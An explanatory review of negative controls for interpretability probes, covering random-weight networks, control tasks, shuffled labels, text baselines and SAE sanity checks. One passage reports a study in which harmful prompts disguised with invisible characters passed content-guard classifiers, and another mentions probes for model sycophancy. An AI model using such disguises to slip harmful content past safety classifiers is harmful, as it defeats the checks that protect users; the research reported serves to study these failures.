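# Negative controls for interpretability probes: testing the probe on a model that lacks the capability

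## What a probe measures and why it needs a negative control

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One of its most common tools is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from the network's internal activations. The property may be a part of speech, the truth of a statement, or whether a prompt is harmful. A probe can predict well for reasons that have little to do with what the network computes, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the network has worked the property out. Researchers therefore use a negative control, in which they run the same procedure on a case where the effect should be absent and check whether the signal goes away. They disagree about what that case should be. Some use a network with untrained weights, some keep the trained network and alter the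 labels, and others look for a trained model that cannot do the task at all.

### From activations to a score

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, while its weights stay fixed after training. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds the update to them. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and many probes use it as input. A researcher picks a layer and a token position, often the last token of the prompt, and stores the vector found there for every example in a dataset.

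*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, treats the network and the probe as two separate functions. The network maps an input to an output and produces a representation of the input at each layer. The probe maps one of those representations to a guess at the property. A linear probe computes a weighted sum plus a constant, *s* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the representation and *w* has one weight for each number in *h*. A positive *s* counts as a "yes". Training picks the *w* and *b* that best fit a set of labelled examples, while the network stays frozen.

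The score has to come from examples the probe was not trained on, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly whatever their labels. How much the held-out examples should differ from the training examples is a matter of judgement. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Their questions used 30 logical structures, and they trained each probe on 29 of them and scored it on the thirtieth, so that it could not benefit from having seen the same form of argument in different words.

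Accuracy is the simplest score, but it depends on the threshold the probe uses to separate yes from no. Many researchers prefer AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The prompt at 0.9 scores higher than all three harmless ones, and the prompts at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the AUROC, but it may greatly reduce the accuracy.

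### Decodable, computed, used

A held-out score well above chance supports the claim that the property is decodable, i.e., that a classifier of this kind can recover it from these activations. Researchers often make two stronger claims as well. One is that the network computed the property, meaning that its layers made the property easier to recover than it already was from the input. The other is that the network uses the property to produce its answer.

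A probe can decode a property from a model's representations even if the model did nothing to compute it. John Hewitt, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanies his 2019 paper with Percy Liang, observes that nobody credits a camera with learning to classify images just because a classifier trained on its pictures can label them. The pictures contain the information, but the classifier learned to extract the labels. The same problem arises in language models when the embeddings already carry the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, reports an experiment with a small model, Pythia-160m, in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone, before any layer had run, gave an R² (the share of variation a prediction accounts for) of about 0.45.

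A probe's score cannot show whether the network uses a property, because researchers train the probe afterwards and it plays no part in producing the network's output. To test for use, researchers must change or delete the property in the activations and see how the output changes. Belinkov describes two such studies with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) adjusted a language model's activations along a probe's gradients, and the model improved on sentences built to test subject–verb agreement, which suggests that it relied on the information the probe had found. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and found that removing a property sometimes did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the property was easy to decode.

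Negative controls bear mainly on the gap between decodable and computed. They cannot stand in for an intervention, however carefully a researcher chooses them.

### How a probe scores well for the wrong reason

Belinkov imagines an experiment that yields a score of 87.8 and asks what to compare it with. Chance, the obvious baseline, is usually too lenient, because a probe can beat it in several ways even on activations where the network has computed nothing of interest.

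The words of the input are often enough to predict the label. To measure this, researchers train a classifier on the text alone, without the network's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual method, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). Each prompt becomes a list with one number per vocabulary word, which is higher the more often the word occurs in the prompt and lower if most prompts contain it. The classifier is a logistic regression, like the probe, but it is trained on these lists instead of activations. In an experiment on ten emotions in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), guessing gives 10.0% accuracy and a probe with shuffled labels gives 10.6%. The real probe reaches 63.6%, 53 points above the shuffled-label probe, but the word-count classifier reaches 54.6%, which leaves only nine points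 that the network's layers may have added.

How much probes outperform word counts varies from one property to another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which studies models that agree with or flatter their users, a word-count classifier on responses from Gemma-3-12B reached an AUROC of 0.97 on one dataset and 0.91 on another, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.97 from activations and 0.83 from word counts, and attributes the difference to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning is lost when words are counted separately. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence about the model's internals only insofar as it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. That is a sound burden of proof, but a tie doesn't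 prove that the network hasn't represented the property, because a network that had fully worked it out would also tie with word counts if the words were enough to predict it.

A probe may also memorise. Activations tend to carry the identity of the current word, so a probe can memorise each word's part of speech and score well on new sentences that reuse those words. In safety research, a probe can memorise whole prompts. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied two content guards, which are models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained a probe on harmful and harmless prompts in plain text, then scored this transferred probe on disguised versions of the same prompts without refitting it. With invisible characters between the letters, 17 in 100 prompts on one guard and 23 in 100 on the other looked like cases where the guard had represented the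 harmful content but let it through. When they kept the scored prompts out of the probe's training data, the counts fell to 8 and 7.

In the same study, harmful and harmless prompts differed in length under every disguise, so the labels were correlated with length. Under an ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the labels freely to estimate chance scores, the probe appeared to work on 17 of 19 disguises for one guard and 12 of 19 for the other. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, those counts fell to 6 and 7. Position in a text can also confound a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by telling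 early from late. Position explained only part of the probes' success, however. Among states at the same position, all 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

Searching over layers can also inflate a probe's score. A researcher who probes 32 layers and reports the best has 32 chances to get a high score by luck. If the layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of passing a significance test on pure noise, at least one would pass about 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Villuri and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the layer using only the training examples. This made almost no difference (about 0.001), as one would expect when the same layer scored best in all 30 rounds for their smallest model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports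 a best-layer figure but labels it an optimistic upper bound.

The best-known demonstration that searching through many measurements can produce false positives comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. The software tested each of 8,064 small volumes (voxels) separately and found 16 active at a threshold of p < 0.001, but none remained active after a correction for the number of tests.

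### The logic of a negative control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" as a name for any full analysis that still returns an explanation when researchers run it on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. The paper says that correcting for multiple tests removes some of these artifacts but not others, in which the effect is large relative to chance but no larger than in a randomised network. For the second kind, researchers need a better comparison than chance, and researchers in other sciences have considered in detail what makes a comparison good.

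Laboratory scientists often repeat an experiment with the key ingredient left out, or measure an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) popularised the idea in epidemiology, where researchers mostly observe people rather than assign treatments to them. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates the two conditions for a valid control. The control must have no causal connection with the exposure or outcome of interest, and it must share the bias that could distort the real comparison.

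Suppose that old people who take an influenza vaccine are less likely to die in winter than those who do not. The vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more willing to take it. Hip fractures can help tell these explanations apart, because the vaccine does not prevent them but good general health makes them less common. If vaccinated people also break fewer hips, health probably explains at least part of the difference in deaths. An outcome unaffected by general health would be useless as a control, because it would show no difference whether or not healthier people were more likely to be vaccinated.

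Both conditions also apply to probes. The control must lack the effect the researcher wants to detect, and it must keep everything else that could raise the score, such as the wording and length of the prompts, the number of weights in the probe, and the search over layers. The second condition is easy to neglect. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about video, includes a control that does not meet it. Every version of an item ends in the same token, so the embeddings at that position are identical and a probe must score exactly 0.500. The paper uses this score to check the wiring but not as evidence, because a correctly wired probe could not score anything else.

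A control can appear to meet both conditions and still mislead. A statistical review, also titled *Negative controls*, warns that opposing biases may cancel out and produce a null result, and that a control may have a bias that the real comparison lacks. A positive control, which is a run where researchers know the effect is present, helps guard against a different problem, a procedure that never detects an effect.

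The candidates for the null case in probing differ in which part of the experiment they take away:

| Null case | Holds fixed | Removes | Spurious success it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Trained network, inputs, probe design | The link between activations and labels | Errors in the pipeline; lucky layers, if the control repeats the search |
| Control task (random labels under a fixed rule, e.g., one per word) | Trained network, inputs, probe design | Any meaning in the labels | Memorising |
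| Random-weight network | Architecture, inputs, real labels, probe design | What training put into the weights | Information that passes through without learning |
| Text-only classifier | Input text, real labels | The network | Telltale words, length, format |
| Floored model | Inputs, real labels, probe design, a trained network | Success on the task | Whatever a trained network offers short of the ability |
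| Inputs the model cannot handle | Trained network, real labels, transferred probe | The model's ability to recover the content | Length, format and other traces that survive the change of input |

Some weakened versions of an experiment look like null cases but aren't. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that compresses the activations to 64 random features, but cautions that the result is not a chance baseline because the compressed vectors keep some of the original information.

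The two bottom rows of the table depend on inferring ability from behaviour. Zhang and colleagues could not test the guard directly, since its fixed format allows it only to classify, so they took as their null the disguises that its base model (the general model from which its developers built the guard) never decoded. A floored model is also defined only by its outputs, which are at chance, or never correct where guessing cannot succeed. The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 questions. Half called for NO, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, against 0.759 for a word-overlap baseline and 0.642 for a separate text encoder. That model was floored, but it would have made a poor negative control because its activations contained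 the information needed to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. A non-capable model, one that lacks the ability altogether, is harder to find, and wrong answers alone do not identify it.

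## The case for an untrained network as the null

A random-weight network leaves much less room for doubt than a floored model, because researchers know from how they built it that it has no mechanism only training could produce. With a floored model, they have to infer this from its behaviour. They can also keep nearly everything else the same as in the trained network, including the number of layers, the vector length, the prompts and the kind of probe. If the probe scores equally well on both networks, its score is no evidence that the network learned anything about the property from training.

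The control also doesn't require training a second model, and for some models the untrained version is already public. The research group EleutherAI, for example, published the weights that each language model in its Pythia family had before the first training step.

Researchers were already making this comparison in 2018. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most influence a network's output, and found that some maps still looked plausible after they randomised the network's weights. Conneau and colleagues (2018) probed sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector, for properties such as sentence length and verb tense. Probes on untrained encoders scored well above chance. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found the same for part of speech and other grammatical labels in recurrent networks, the main language architecture before transformers,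 but probes on the untrained networks did less well when they had fewer labelled examples to learn from.

### What random layers preserve

Random layers change their input a great deal but preserve most of the information in it. The simplest random layer multiplies its input *x* by a square matrix *W* of random numbers, giving *h* = *Wx*. *W* has an inverse with probability 1. If a linear probe with weights *w* can read the property from *x*, a probe on *h* with weights (*W*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* gives the same score, because ((*W*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*)·*h* = *w*·*W*⁻¹*Wx* = *w*·*x*. With enough examples, training will find weights close to these.

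Layers in a transformer also apply non-linear functions, which may have no inverse. The residual stream limits the loss of information because the original embedding remains one term of the sum, though each random update makes that term somewhat harder to pick out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* measures this effect in an experiment on place names that randomises every layer of Pythia-160m but keeps the trained embeddings. The probe's R² fell from about 0.45 on the embeddings to about 0.38 after the last random layer, so the probe could still explain more than four fifths of the variance it had explained from the embeddings.

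An untrained network preserves the identity of each token because every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector, even if that vector is random. BERT, an early transformer that many probing studies use, also preserves position because it adds a vector for each position to the vector for each token. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, computes weighted averages over the text. When its weights are random, each position receives a mixture of the words around it, which still carries some information about what those words are.

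A probe on a random-weight network can therefore learn most things that depend on which words occur and where. Part of speech largely depends on the word itself, since most words nearly always have the same one. If the embeddings are random too, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are unrelated, so the probe has to learn the part of speech of each word separately. That may be why probes on Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks did so much worse when trained on fewer examples.

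### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Much of the recent evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to reconstruct another network's activations. An SAE's single hidden layer is usually many times wider than the activation vector, but only a few of its hidden units, called latents, may be active at once. Researchers hope each latent will represent one recognisable concept, whereas single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated ones. Because an SAE learns without labels, researchers must judge afterwards whether its latents mean anything. They usually leave this to a language model, which reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes an explanation. A second step checks how well the explanation predicts where else the latent is active.

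Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their SAEs were 64 times as wide as the activation vector, with 32 latents active at a time. From each SAE they drew 100 latents at random. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the explanations and then had to tell passages in which the marked words really did activate the latent from passages in which they did not. An AUROC summarises how well it did. Besides the ordinary trained model, Heap and colleagues tested four altered versions:

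- a model with every weight redrawn at random, embeddings included, using the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, except that the trained embeddings (and the matrix that turns the final vectors into word predictions) stayed in place;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with its input replaced by noise, so that a token got a new random vector each time it occurred.

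In the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random-weight versions overlapped across the layers. Only the control stayed near chance, as Heap and colleagues had expected. It had trained weights but took noise as input, so its tokens had no stable vectors. Its low scores show that the scoring procedure doesn't produce high scores for everything. In this model, then, the score depended mostly on each token having a stable vector and very little on training.

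For example, in the model with all its weights redrawn, one latent at layer 20 responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another, at layer 28 of the version with trained embeddings, responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". A latent that responds to a single token is easy to explain and predict, so it can score well even though it reveals nothing the network has computed beyond the token itself. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens, and found an effect of training that the average score had missed. The spread grew with depth in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but not in the random-weight versions.

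There is also a mathematical reason to expect such results for SAEs. Under the superposition hypothesis, an activation is a sum of features, of which only a few are active at a time, packed into fewer dimensions than there are features. If *z* lists the strengths of the features and *D* holds their directions, an activation is *x* = *Dz* plus noise. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z* plus noise, so the same sparse features point in new directions, and an SAE can look for them there as well as before. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks create some sparsity themselves. They passed artificial data through a random two-layer network, and its outputs were about as easy to describe with a few active latents whether or not the inputs had any sparse structure. They leave open whether preserved or created sparsity matters more in language models.

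Trained and random networks do not always match. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in the smallest models, and they cite earlier work in which explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. They also cite a chess study in which SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Their explanation is that rare words in a text often correspond to concepts, while a useful chess concept such as a fork (one piece attacking two at once) need not correspond to anything rare in the input. A random-weight network is therefore a harder baseline to beat when the property can be read almost directly from the input than when it takes work to compute.

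A more recent experiment uses trained language models and randomizes part of the SAE instead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of an SAE at or near random values and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In the headline results, these baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with single latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts by changing latents. The results bear on whether a high score shows that the SAE has found the features the model uses, not on whether the language model learned anything, since it was trained in every case.

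Even on that question, the baselines are less random than they sound. On reconstruction, interpretability and editing, the baseline that came closest to the ordinary SAE let each direction move during training, as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A unit vector at that limit has the form 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*, where *r* is the starting direction and *u* can be any unit vector at right angles to it. Training can therefore give every latent a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction, which is high for a space of 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variance reconstructed by one type of SAE fell from 0.85 to 0.58, while the partly free version reached 0.79. The fully frozen version did better in probing, where it matched the ordinary SAE at 0.70 in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues attribute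 this to the number of latents, over 70,000 in Gemma, some of which will line up with almost any concept by chance.

They also ran what was in effect a positive control, on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were common and others rare, as in real data, all four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can evidently score well on reconstruction while missing most of the features.

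### Testing a score against random networks

The title experiment of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT with random weights. For each layer, it averaged the token vectors in each sentence, computed the principal components of these averages, and tested whether each component correlated with the review being positive or negative. Many did at *p* < 0.05. The experiment deliberately omitted any correction for the number of tests, which should make these correlations disappear, according to the paper. A simple probe trained on the same activations also performed better than chance.

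The paper sorts failures of interpretability into four types. Estimation error covers chance variation between datasets or random seeds, and missing corrections for multiple tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher fits a linear probe to a property that the network doesn't represent linearly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The last type is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, for example when a paper reports that a property is decodable and concludes that the network computes it. The film-review experiment combines estimation error, which ordinary statistics can deal with, and this kind of mismatch, which random-weight networks help with.

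To make the comparison exact, the paper turns it into a hypothesis test. A researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and records the score, then repeats it on *B* randomised networks. If *k* of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, none of which scores as high as the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 networks, three of which score at least as high, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.040. Using more networks allows smaller p-values, but the test is valid for any number. The test compares the trained network's score with those of random networks, so a large margin over guessing is not significant if random networks have it too.

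The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. For sentiment, with 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance. But at each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one or better, so the trained network's advantage was not significant at the 5% threshold. That advantage grew in the later layers, and the result doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. Averaging the tokens of a sentence leaves something close to a count of each word, which is already a good predictor of sentiment in film reviews.

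In the part-of-speech experiment, on 500 sentences of news text, only the middle layers of BERT stayed above the random networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information, since much of it is present in the token embeddings and survives random layers. The test measures how much the trained network adds to that. In the place-name experiment, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and by its final layers the trained Pythia-160m beat them by about 25 standard deviations. That number is so large because the spread between random networks was very small, and the paper describes the improvement in R² as slight.

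The paper also overstates what the test shows when it claims that with fully random weights "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". At a 5% threshold, a fresh random network would still pass up to one time in twenty. Testing every layer separately gives it many chances to pass, so researchers still need to correct for multiple tests.

The test also doesn't help with non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deeper problem. Its example is a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other still holds a copy of the input. A researcher could say that the network works through *A*, through *B* or through both, and each account predicts the output perfectly. Comparisons with random networks cannot distinguish between these accounts. To do that, the researcher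 has to set *A* to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which the account that mentions only *B* fails to predict.

### Graded nulls

The main objection to the untrained network is that it lacks everything the trained model learned, not only the ability being tested. Suppose a probe for logical validity scores 0.95 on a trained model and 0.70 on a random one. The trained model may compute which conclusions follow, but it has also learned which words are similar in meaning, where clauses begin and end, and what arguments usually look like. Any of these could make the labels easier to predict and account for the difference of 0.25. Beating a random network is therefore a minimum requirement for a claim about a particular ability, and it is easy to meet for properties that take real computation.

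The method of randomizing the network also matters. Heap and colleagues found that models with weights redrawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights behaved more like the trained model than the untrained one did, probably because training changes the size of the weights considerably. If a trained network beats its own starting point, part of the gap may therefore come from scale alone. Heap and colleagues also cite work in which training only the embeddings gave otherwise random transformers surprising algorithmic abilities, so random layers can perform useful operations on suitable inputs.

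*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers the main objection with a range of nulls that leave part of the model intact. It states that "different nulls answer different questions" and recommends that researchers report which one they chose. What a null leaves intact determines which question it answers.

Randomising all the weights tests whether the score depends on training at all. Randomising the layers but keeping the trained embeddings, as in the place-name experiment, tests whether the layers add anything to what the embeddings already hold. Block-local re-initialisation randomises a single layer (block) of an otherwise trained network to test whether the signal depends on what that layer learned. The best place to probe is directly after the randomised layer, because all later layers receive input unlike any in training. A signal that weakens in those layers may only reflect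 general damage.

A random rotation multiplies the activations at one layer by a matrix that turns the space while keeping all lengths and angles. It doesn't work as a null for an ordinary linear probe, because a probe refitted to the rotated activations can reproduce every score it gave before. If *R* is the rotation, *w* the probe's weights and *h* an activation vector, then (*Rw*)·(*Rh*) = *w*·*h*. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't change this. A rotation is informative when the claim concerns particular directions, for example that one neuron stands for one concept, or that a probe fitted earlier will still work without refitting. Those claims should fail after a rotation, and if they still appear to hold, the analysis contains an error.

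Partly trained checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, can help show when the signal appeared. If a probe reads the property equally well from a checkpoint that predates the ability, the signal cannot depend on the ability. Of these nulls, a late checkpoint comes closest to isolating one capability, because it already has most of the finished model's vocabulary and grammar. But it usually falls short of the finished model in other ways too. The researcher must also judge that the checkpoint lacks the ability, normally because it fails the task, and a trained model that fails a task may still have structure related to it. The researcher therefore can't be certain that the ability is absent, as they could with a random-weight network. Shuffled labels, which the paper also lists among its nulls, avoid this problem because they leave the trained network unchanged.

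## The case for keeping the trained model and changing the labels or the observer

Researchers who keep the trained network don't have to decide what another model lacks. They can instead look for other ways to get the same score from the same inputs. For example, they can train the probe on random labels, which the network cannot have learned, and measure how many it gets right. They can also try to predict the real labels without the activations, from the text, its length or its format, as an outside observer could.

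### Random labels under a fixed rule

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed control tasks for probes that read grammar. They pointed out that a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task, provided that the activations still identify the input. A control task measures this ability. It keeps the network, the sentences and the set of possible labels, but draws a new label at random for each word in the vocabulary. The word then keeps that label wherever it occurs. For the sentence "Dogs love long walks", the labels might be:

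| | dogs | love | long | walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real part of speech | noun | verb | adjective | noun |
| Control label | verb | adjective | noun | adjective |

In "She walks home", "walks" is a verb, but its control label is still "adjective". Nothing about the grammar or meaning of "dogs" helps a probe predict its control label, and learning that label doesn't help it predict the label for "cats". The probe has to memorise a label for every word and recognise the word when it comes up again.

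Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If both accuracies are high, the probe may have memorised answers on the real task too. Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, using 45 part-of-speech labels. They compared a linear probe with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer. They also ran both probes on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors as input.

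| Representation | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained network | MLP | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On layer 1, the MLP scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points higher on the random labels. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random labels right, so a simple probe can still memorise. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its real-task accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't improve selectivity.

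The results for layer 2 suggest that this control can reveal learning that an accuracy comparison with a random-weight network could miss. The linear probe was hardly more accurate at predicting parts of speech from layer 2 than from the untrained network, but it was 10.5 points worse at memorising random labels from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to extract from layer 2, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% accuracy on parts of speech must rely on something else that the layer acquired in training.

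A control task can also detect a probe that scores well without using the activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained MLP probes to recover a model's answers to simple questions, such as the colour of an object. For colours, the right answer was among the probe's ten highest-scoring words more than 82% of the time. The probes relied on how often each answer occurred rather than on the activations, and the control task exposed six such false positives.

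Some later papers, including *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, use the name "control task" for an ordinary shuffle of the labels. A shuffle assigns labels example by example, so no rule connects the training examples to the test examples. Even a probe that has memorised its entire training set should score at chance on new examples, which means the shuffle can't be used to measure how much the probe memorised.

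A probe can also pass a shuffled-label control very easily. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to sort the evidence behind a question into three classes. The probes scored between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, and the paper presents this difference as a sign that the probes depend on meaningful labels. But a probe that read only the length of the prompt would show the same pattern if length predicted the real labels, because shuffling would also remove the correlation between length and label.

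### The argument over memorising

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question that control tasks are meant to answer. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score shows that the representation encodes the structure or only that the probe learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. In their view a probe estimates the mutual information between the label *T* and the representation *R*:

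*I*(*T*;*R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T*|*R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the representation, and *H*(*T*|*R*) is the uncertainty afterwards. A probe's expected loss on new examples (its cross-entropy) is never lower than *H*(*T*|*R*), which nobody can compute directly. Subtracting that loss from *H*(*T*) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the label. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can train and shouldn't penalise it for being flexible.

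Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks give a word the same label in every sentence, although real words, such as "walks", are often ambiguous. The best solution to a control task is a look-up table that returns the stored label for a known word and the most common label for an unknown one. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, even though knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising.

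Their alternative, the control function, keeps the real labels and removes information from the representation. In their experiments it replaced the vector for a word in its sentence with a fixed vector for that word from fastText, a method that ignores the sentence. The gain is the difference in information:

gain = *I*(*T*;*R*) − *I*(*T*;*c*(*R*))

where *c* is the control function. They measured the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, where *H*(*T*) was 3.61 bits, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on the sentence, it did better in all eleven, but by at most 12% of *H*(*T*).

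The estimated gain was negative in six languages, reaching −0.13 bits in Turkish. In theory the gain cannot be negative, because the control function only removes information. The probes had failed to extract all the information in BERT's vectors, so the measurement depended on the probe.

As Pimentel and colleagues point out, the theory also implies that a perfect probe would teach researchers about the language and nothing about BERT, if BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors would contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract a property, but they don't propose one. This conclusion restores much of the case for limiting the probe, since a limited probe is one rough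 way to measure ease.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction by splitting the probe's loss into parts:

loss = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*;*R*) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probe's predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Zhu and Rudzicz argue that a low loss can come either from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. The equation doesn't quite support this, because KL is never negative, so a low loss on new examples requires an informative representation however good the probe is.

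The distinction matters for comparisons. Suppose *H*(*T*) is 3.6 bits and two layers each hold 3.4 bits of information about the label. The lowest possible loss is then 0.2 bits for both. If the probe's loss is 0.1 bits above that minimum on one layer and 0.4 above it on the other, the losses are 0.3 and 0.6, and the layers look different although they hold the same amount of information.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent, apart from terms that don't matter for choosing a probe. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. That is true of shuffled labels, but Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which the representation encodes. The experiments don't establish equivalence either, because the two criteria often ranked probes differently. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation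 between them was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because two versions of the same criterion, one using accuracy and the other cross-entropy, agreed about as well (0.06 to 0.18).

### Control accuracy depends on the model too

Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on the small version of GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They used a linear probe, an MLP probe and a method that reads the label from the model's own next-token prediction. For the third method, they trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to steer the model towards the task, and kept the model's weights fixed. They ran all three methods on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

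| Method | Trained: real (%) | Trained: control (%) | Selectivity | Random: real (%) | Random: control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The two controls lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. On the random model, it scored barely above always guessing the most common part of speech (12.6%), which suggests that it learns little by itself. But it had the worst selectivity of the three methods. Li and colleagues resolved the contradiction by running the control task on the random model, where accuracy fell for every method and collapsed for prompting. Control accuracy therefore depends both on a method's flexibility and on how easily the method can identify words from a given representation.

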